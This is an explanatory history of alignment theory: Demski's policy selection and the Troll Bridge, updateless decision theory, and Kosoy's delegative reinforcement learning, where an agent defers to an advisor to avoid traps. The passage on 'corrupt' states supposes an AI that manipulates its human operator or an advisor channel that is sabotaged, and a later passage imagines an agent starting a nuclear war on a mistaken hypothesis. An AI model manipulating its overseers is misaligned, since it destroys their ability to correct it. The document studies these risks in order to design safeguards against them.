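The method therefore depends on a good choice of f. If f grows quickly, the agent may already know the fact it should be ignoring. A slower f covers mathematical coins that are easier to compute, but the market has less time to form sensible beliefs and takes longer to find good policies. The researcher Stuart Armstrong commented on the post, asking whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and immediately decide what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to detect them.

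Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solved more problems at once than any other known trick. The proofs cover only long-run behavior, and there was no principled way to choose f. The agent also couldn't keep thinking about which policy to use, because it was committed to its early choice. Demski had hoped for a theory of how an agent can think longer and still endorse its earlier choices, and policy selection didn't provide one.

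### The Troll Bridge

Policy selection also appears to fail a problem devised mainly by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. Staying yields 5 and crossing safely yields 10. But if the agent is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring.

An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only when it explores. The bridge blows up every time it crosses, which seems to confirm the belief. Eisenstat's argument shows that an agent that starts out with the right belief should eventually stop crossing too. The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that a formal system that can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

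Let S be "if the agent crosses, its utility is 0", and suppose the market has a proof of S by day f(n). If its prices are consistent enough by then, they make crossing worth less than the 5 from staying, so the best policy is to stay. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, as S requires. The agent can use this argument to prove that if S is provable, S is true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. It then stays except when exploring, and gets 5 instead of 10.

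The argument does not assume that crossing without exploring is dangerous. A slower-growing f only delays the failure, since the early market will eventually find the proof as long as f keeps growing.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did not believe the argument at first look. Its claims hold only for "sufficiently large" n, and Christiano thought that both this phrase and Löb's theorem needed very careful handling. Christiano suggested considering a trader who starts with 90% of the money and strongly wants to cross. Demski replied that in one version of logical induction, the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, so a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt the trader immediately. In other versions the price approaches $1 quickly but does not jump. Demski would have been surprised if these versions behaved very differently, but accepted that the difference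 might block the proof. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, so in 2017 the failure was likely but not established.

The Troll Bridge eventually changed Demski's view of counterfactuals. The 2017 post had already suggested that there is no single correct set of them, and that an agent gets different pictures of a problem when it uses different amounts of computing power. By April 2021, Demski thought people had been wrong to look for a correct procedure for counterfactuals at all. Demski instead wanted a short list of constraints on counterfactual beliefs, similar to the laws of probability. Those laws rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs, such as giving rain and no rain probabilities that don't add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely anyone should think rain is.

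An agent with this much freedom could suppose that it had proved S and still expect crossing to yield 10. It would then cross without exploring, the bridge would hold, and S would be false. S being provable would no longer imply that S is true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

Demski also argued that the freedom must have limits. If an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. Demski therefore wanted the two to agree about the real world, but not necessarily under every supposition. It was unclear how an agent would learn to make them agree.

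Suppose the transparent box in Newcomb's problem holds $1 and the opaque one can hold $10. Most of the market's money backs the CDT view that the contents don't depend on the agent's choice. One trader correctly bets that an agent taking both boxes would get only $1. The agent takes one box and finds $10, and market prices then imply that taking both would have yielded $11. A bet conditional on taking both boxes would now be void, but a counterfactual bet isn't, so the trader loses money despite being right.

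Demski called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out, but this example shows how much of that mathematics was missing. A commenter added that a troll could blow up the bridge if the system producing the agent's counterfactuals was inconsistent. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern if the system came to resemble ordinary logic.

### How much an agent should ignore

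Choosing f is harder when there is more than one agent. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski considered Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An updateless agent can commit to driving straight, and an opponent that only reacts to the commitment has to swerve. But if both drivers are updateless, each tries to commit first, which Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents have less time to think, and they have to choose whole policies, which is harder than choosing single actions. Demski thought they needed to learn about each other to coordinate, and had come to doubt that agents should be updateless about logic. Being updateless about ordinary observations still seemed right to Demski, who was nevertheless uncomfortable treating logic and observations so differently.

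A commenter argued that thinking more would not let anyone exploit an agent. If an opponent made itself reckless to win at Chicken, the agent could crash on purpose, which would give the opponent a reason not to become reckless. Someone else asked the commenter to imagine playing against a machine that could simulate them. A human who drove straight could expect the machine to foresee it and swerve, much as the human in Slepnev's number game gets away with writing 9.

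Around 2024, Richard Ngo asked in a comment on the policy selection post why the agent shouldn't add another stage. It could use the market on day f(f(n)) to choose how to use the market on day f(n), and use that market to choose how to use the one on day n. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave more decisions to a very ignorant early market. Soto considered the general problem unsolvable, because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them, and so updated on them, or was lucky in its prior. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to ignore. An AI that ignored too much might give control to beings that people don't think exist, and one that ignored too little might miss chances to cooperate.

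The 2026 post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* discusses this kind of cooperation, in which agents can't communicate and each acts on what it infers about the other. One commenter thought that updateless policies are good at exploiting existing coordination but don't help to establish it between agents that have never considered each other. To establish it, the agents might have to do some "logical updating" by letting a shared computation, such as a contract, influence their policies. Other commenters doubted that such trades could work, because an agent would have too many possible partners to model and those partners would want different things.

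The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers agents that commit to a policy without having thought of every relevant possibility. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior and follows the policy it now thinks it should have chosen at the outset.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) considers a repeated version of the problem, in which Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, always on the basis of the same coin toss or the same digit of π. An updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski expected many readers to feel after a hundred weeks that they were wasting money on a world that never existed.

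A second example is an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to a world where lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to update on its observations. If the reward is large enough, this agent refuses ordinary counterfactual muggings on Earth, even after learning that it isn't in the lizards' world. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior contains many such possibilities.

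Demski's tentative remedy, "eventual learning", brings back the function f. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The agent pays Omega for a while but eventually accepts how the coin landed.

Demski also gave an example that treats the choice as a bargain between the two possible outcomes. The agent starts with $500, Omega will ask for payment up to five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two cases. Paying twice leaves it with $20,500 or $300, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero.

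One commenter objected that worlds rewarding a behaviour might be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but still expected a broad prior to cause trouble in many situations unless it was designed not to. Another commenter wrote that "we truly cannot have our cake and eat it", since an agent either updates and risks learning something harmful, or doesn't and remains stuck with its prior. Demski answered that an agent facing many such choices could update in some and not in others. This compromise leaves open how often the agent should update.

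The standard argument against any such compromise is that an agent that updates would want to rewrite itself as an updateless one. Demski responded that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its own decision theory either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched some basic results about when agents using several versions of UDT would keep their decision theory.

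In a December 2025 comment on the 2024 post, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that an agent cannot both follow its prior perfectly and learn. She thinks it should rely on its prior about physics and learn about logic from experience. She compared the conflict to the problem of irreversible mistakes, where an agent has to rely on its prior to be careful, but its caution prevents it from learning about some opportunities.

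## Learning from an advisor when mistakes can be permanent

The guarantees behind policy selection, like most of those for logical induction itself, hold only in the long run. In 2017 forum users debated how useful such guarantees are. Tarn Fletcher had linked to *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a Tumblr post whose author joined the discussion and gave the name Rob. Rob accepted the theorems but not the paper's informal argument that they were promising. Rob mainly criticized the requirement that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits.

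Rob objected that this requirement rules out endless profits without limiting how long the market takes to stop them. On any given day, the market may not yet have begun to take a particular trader into account. If the algorithm were changed to stop adding traders after some absurdly large number, the theorems would fail, but nobody alive would ever see a different price. Rob compared this to two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method homes in on the answer, while trying every fraction in an arbitrary order is a poor method even though it eventually gets as close as one likes.

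Kosoy replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about limits, and that the paper was an existence proof. It showed that some algorithm can meet the conditions, which was not obvious, unlike the existence of a slow way to find a zero. She compared it to learning theory, which guarantees that a neural network that best fits enough data will also do well on new data. Finding the best fit is intractable in general, so people use gradient descent, which works in practice, though nobody understood why. Kosoy expected logical induction to have practical analogues too.

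Another commenter, Alex, thought the problem was worse than slowness, because no computable function can determine how long a logical inductor must run before a price is close to its final value. Such a function would make it possible to separate all provable sentences from all disprovable ones, which no program can do. Kosoy answered that no learner can be guaranteed to be right by a fixed date, because two hypotheses that first differ on a distant day look identical until then. A learner can instead limit its total mistakes. In logical induction, a trader that starts with a smaller share of the money can win more in total before prices catch up.

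Kosoy granted that the no-exploitation requirement was too weak on its own, and Rob said that results for a well-chosen ordering of traders would be interesting. Rob's criticism still applies to anyone who uses the theorems to justify trusting a price on a particular day. A limit on the number of mistakes is reassuring only if the learner can recover from each one.

### Why traps defeat ordinary guarantees

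Kosoy spent much of 2017 on learners that may not be able to recover from their mistakes. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its regret is the gap between the value it obtains and the value the best policy would have obtained. A typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is impossible for an agent that falls into a trap, which is a state where it loses a fixed share of all attainable value and can't leave. The agent then keeps losing at the same rate forever.

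Kosoy later illustrated the difficulty with a panel of two buttons. One sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell, and an agent that presses neither within a minute also goes to Hell. Two possible worlds differ in which button leads to Heaven, and no algorithm can do well in both because the agent can't tell them apart before it has to choose. Therefore no agent can have low regret in every computable environment, not even AIXI with its unlimited computing power. The usual theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the environment regularly resets or has no traps.

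A Bayesian agent can still choose whatever looks best on average according to its prior, but this may make it too cautious to learn. If it thinks that lifting its left arm might well send it to Hell, it never lifts the arm and never finds out otherwise. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia". She proposed giving the agent an advisor who already knows which actions are dangerous.

### An advisor who knows the reward

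Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the first model in mid-2017. In each round the agent either acts or lets the advisor act and watches. The agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function, and it never sees a reward. The advisor knows both, so the agent can use the advisor's actions to learn what is valuable as well as what is safe.

A reward n rounds ahead has weight e^(−n/t), so roughly the next t rounds matter. Kosoy scales total utility to lie between 0 and 1. One round's reward is then worth about 1/t, while a trap reduces utility by a constant amount however large t is. The agent may follow a different policy for each t. It "learns" a set of environments if, in every one of them, its shortfall from the best possible utility tends to zero as t grows. Kosoy proved that if some agent can learn a countable set of environments, so can a Bayesian agent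 whose prior gives each of them nonzero probability. To show that the Bayesian agent learns the set, it is therefore enough to find one agent that does.

The advisor may make mistakes. For example, it can be a "soft maximizer", which takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is the best utility still attainable after that action. A larger β makes the advisor more reliable. The agent can provably learn any countable set of environments if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

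A commenter summarized where this exponent comes from. The agent acts alone if some action has an expected loss below β⁻¹t^(−1/x), for some x to be chosen, and otherwise it delegates. Over about t rounds, its own mistakes add up to a loss of at most about β⁻¹t^(1−1/x). Each delegation adds a loss of about β⁻¹, because the advisor is imperfect. Each delegation also reveals some minimum amount of information about the environment, and the agent has a limited amount to learn, so there are at most about t^(2/x) delegations, with a total loss of at most about β⁻¹t^(2/x). A larger x means fewer delegations but greater losses from the agent's own mistakes. The two bounds grow at the same rate when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Both are then about β⁻¹t^(2/3), which tends to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

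Kosoy's example has three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. Action 1 yields 0 for one round and action 2 yields 1, and neither changes the agent's situation. If t is a million and the advisor is a soft maximizer with β = t^(2/3) = 10,000, it almost never takes action 0, with a probability of about e^(−10,000). But taking action 1 instead of action 2 loses one round's reward in a million, so the advisor is only e^(0.01), or about 1.01, times as likely to take action 2 as action 1. It takes action 2 about 50.25% of the time, so on its own it gets about half the attainable value.

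The agent can do much better by watching this mediocre advisor. Suppose it knows that the three actions have these effects but not which action has which, so there are six possible environments. The agent delegates on the order of t^(2/3) rounds to the advisor, then always takes the action the advisor took most often. Its utility approaches 1 as t grows. It needs that many rounds because the advisor's bias towards the best action is only about t^(−1/3), and detecting a bias that small takes on the order of t^(2/3) observations.

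A commenter named Tom saw a contradiction in the claim that the agent could obtain nearly all the value. A soft maximizer takes every action with some positive probability, so it might eventually lead the agent into a trap, and an agent with any fixed chance of being trapped has regret that grows in proportion to time. Kosoy answered that Tom was thinking of a single policy that runs for longer and longer. If such a policy has probability p of entering a trap, its regret over t rounds is at least proportional to pt. In Kosoy's model, both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on t. The probability p(t) tends to zero as t grows, so p(t) × t grows more slowly than t.

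This answers the objection only because the advisor becomes more careful as the stakes rise. A human advisor with a fixed chance of a fatal mistake at each delegation, however small, would fail the condition once t was large enough.

Kosoy also thought it unrealistic to assume that the advisor knows the true environment. In a second result, the advisor only has beliefs about it, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. The agent eventually does as well as anyone could expect to, given the advisor's beliefs. This could let designers pass on what they know about dangers without writing it all into the prior by hand, though the agent can still fall into a trap if the advisor is mistaken about it.

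### A merely sane advisor

The first model requires the advisor to take the best action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017) drops this requirement. The agent now sees the rewards, and the environment has finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A "sane" advisor never takes an action that causes a lasting loss of value, and it takes some nearly optimal action with a probability above a fixed number ε. It may otherwise act quite badly.

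The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment. Every T rounds it picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and tries to follow the best plan for that hypothesis. Before acting, it checks whether a sane advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true. If no suitable action passes this check, the agent delegates to the advisor and updates its beliefs based on what the advisor does. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold δ.

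Over n rounds, this agent's regret is of order n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) in the earlier model. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 31,600 rounds' worth of reward instead of 10,000. In the proof, the main losses per round are about δ from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, 1/T from planning in blocks of T rounds, and √(T/(nδ)) from learning which hypothesis is true. Kosoy sets δ to n^(−1/4) and T to n^(1/4), which makes each loss about n^(−1/4) per round, or n^(3/4) in total.

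A sane advisor can be much less competent than a soft maximizer, but it can't have even the tiny chance of entering a trap that a soft maximizer is allowed.

Both models allow for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor is no longer reliable. For example, the agent might have manipulated its human operator, or someone might have sabotaged the channel between them. In the first model, the advisor has to behave as if any corruption would be followed by the worst possible policy. Kosoy considered this far too strong, because by then the agent might know enough to notice the corruption and continue without the advisor. A commenter found the definition of an avoidable event too loose. Being hit in the face with a brick before round 3 counted as avoidable even if the agent's policy made it certain, as long as the blow did no lasting harm.

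In the October model, rewards also become unreliable in corrupt states. The advisor must never move from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and the agent must always have a nearly optimal action that avoids corruption. The bound of n^(3/4) still holds. Kosoy admitted that real humans don't meet these requirements. The model also didn't suit the application she cared about most, using AI to prevent a catastrophe, because it assumes the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe alone.

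Michael Cohen objected in the comments that the result seemed to cover only ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. That would exclude environments with traps, which the theorem was meant to handle. Cohen had found a line in a proof that assumes every state is reachable from the starting state and discards the others. Discarding those states makes no difference, since the agent could never enter them. The assumption also doesn't make the environment ergodic, because the agent may be unable to leave a state it can reach. In the three-action example, the agent can reach the trap in one step, so the trap stays in the model and the environment is not ergodic.

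Cohen also put two question marks after Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only when learning is divided into episodes. This was a better point, because researchers had also proved bounds for environments that never reset, as Kosoy herself noted in 2018. However, those bounds need other assumptions to exclude traps.

Kosoy returned to catastrophes in November 2017. In a new version of the model, the advisor could lose some long-term value while a catastrophe still threatened, and had to be sane only once the danger had passed. The agent could then prevent a catastrophe that the advisor alone probably would not have prevented. On 30 November, Kosoy posted a revised treatment of corruption for the first model and an explanation of why the second does not extend to arbitrary environments.

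### The learning-theoretic agenda

In July 2018 Kosoy set out a wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which treats AI alignment as part of a mathematical theory of intelligence. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes the approach as "desiderata-first", meaning that researchers state precise conditions that would make an AI safe, then look for algorithms that provably meet them. A regret bound can serve as such a condition if the reward reflects what people value.

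The agenda also covered the forum's older problems. Kosoy pointed out that even AIXI, which resembles a CDT agent, would learn to take one box if it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because it would observe that the money appears when it takes one box. She expected learning to solve or dissolve most of decision theory, once researchers had a theory of learners in environments at least as complex as the learners themselves. An environment containing a predictor that can simulate the agent is one example.

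Kosoy acknowledged that relying on an advisor partly shifts the problem of traps to how the advisor learned to avoid them. Children can explore because their parents keep them out of danger, and the parents learned from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole had no advisor. She tentatively suggested that humans live in a fairly forgiving environment. One person or a small group can rarely lead the whole species into a trap, so history resembles a long series of trials in which later people learn from earlier lives. She added that this explanation was not encouraging about humanity's chances with AI.

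A commenter replied that people have avoided some disasters, such as nuclear war and the destruction of the ozone layer, by thinking ahead. They imagined an agent that, like the October algorithm, picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it. If it gave a 5% probability to the idea that nuclear war would do good by eliminating other dangerous technologies, it would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each learning period. Kosoy expected the agent to discard that hypothesis first, but had only a rough idea of how to prove it. The October model's safety check, which an agent without an advisor lacks, would prevent the war as long as the agent still took seriously a hypothesis under which no sane advisor would start one.

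The commenter recommended giving up on guarantees for a broad class of environments and instead finding a prior that suits the actual world and letting the agent maximize expected utility. Kosoy objected that success would then look like a coincidence, whereas intelligence should be something that works in most environments. She also thought a certain optimism had worked well in the past. The first people to experiment with electricity, for example, did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world. The commenter answered that evolution selects the priors that work from among many, so success need not be a coincidence. They agreed that this does not explain why a simple prior can do well in this world. The commenter suggested that part of the reason is that the effects of most local actions fade.

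Kosoy conceded that even the definition of a trap depends on how the uncertainty is described. If a fair coin inside the world determines which button leads to Heaven, there is only one possible environment, and both buttons have a 50% chance of leading there. An agent that presses either one in time has no regret, so neither button is a trap any more by the theory's definition. This is awkward for a theory of safety, because pressing a button is just as dangerous as before.

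Another objection was that an advisor may be sane when acting alone but not when taking over halfway through an AI's plan that they don't understand, such as one to build a nuclear reactor. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. An AI that learned from such an advisor would keep the diary too. The advisor would not build a reactor without reading an explanation first, so the AI would learn to provide one. Kosoy had not yet turned this into a formal result.

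She published a paper on delegative reinforcement learning in 2019. It still required finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and an agent that knew its time horizon in advance. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she described her method as solving a simplified problem and then removing the simplifications. A later proposal, called HTDL, assumes less about the advisor than either delegative model.

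Kosoy's work on complex environments led to infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. The agent considers every environment that fits the hypothesis and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result. Kosoy's 2023 status report on her research agenda included a logic based on this idea and a search for a concise language for expressing hypotheses. One reader of the report thought the agenda was underrated and suggested that automated alignment researchers work on its open problems. In 2025 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proved regret bounds for agents that use these incomplete hypotheses.
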